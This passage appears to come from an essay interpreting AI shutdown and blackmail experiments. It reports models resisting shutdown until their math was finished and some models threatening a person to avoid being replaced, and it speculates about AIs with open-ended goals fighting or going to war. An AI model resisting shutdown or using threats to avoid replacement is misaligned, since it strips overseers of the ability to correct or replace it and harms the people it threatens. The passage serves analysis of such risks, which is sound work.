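Narrow pursuit of a task best explains the models' behavior in the shutdown tests, because they complied once they had finished their math or knew that it no longer mattered. The blackmail is harder to classify. Some models threatened someone to avoid being replaced by a successor with the same goals. They may have been imitating a familiar story, though the ones that distrusted the company's description of the successor could have been reasoning about a goal. At Hugging Face, agents did a lot of instrumental reasoning, but all of it served a test that would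 be over in days.

The arguments about war would apply to an AI with a lasting goal, so people could influence it by making war more damaging or peace more rewarding. These incentives may not work on an AI that is playing a character. If it believed it was Skynet, it might reject a generous offer or start a fight it was certain to lose, because that is what the character would do.

An AI focused on a narrow task, such as a math quiz, should no longer have a reason to fight once the task is finished. But people will want to give a superintelligence tasks with no end point, such as keeping a company ahead of its competitors or a country ahead of its rivals. An AI with a task like that would always have a reason to continue.
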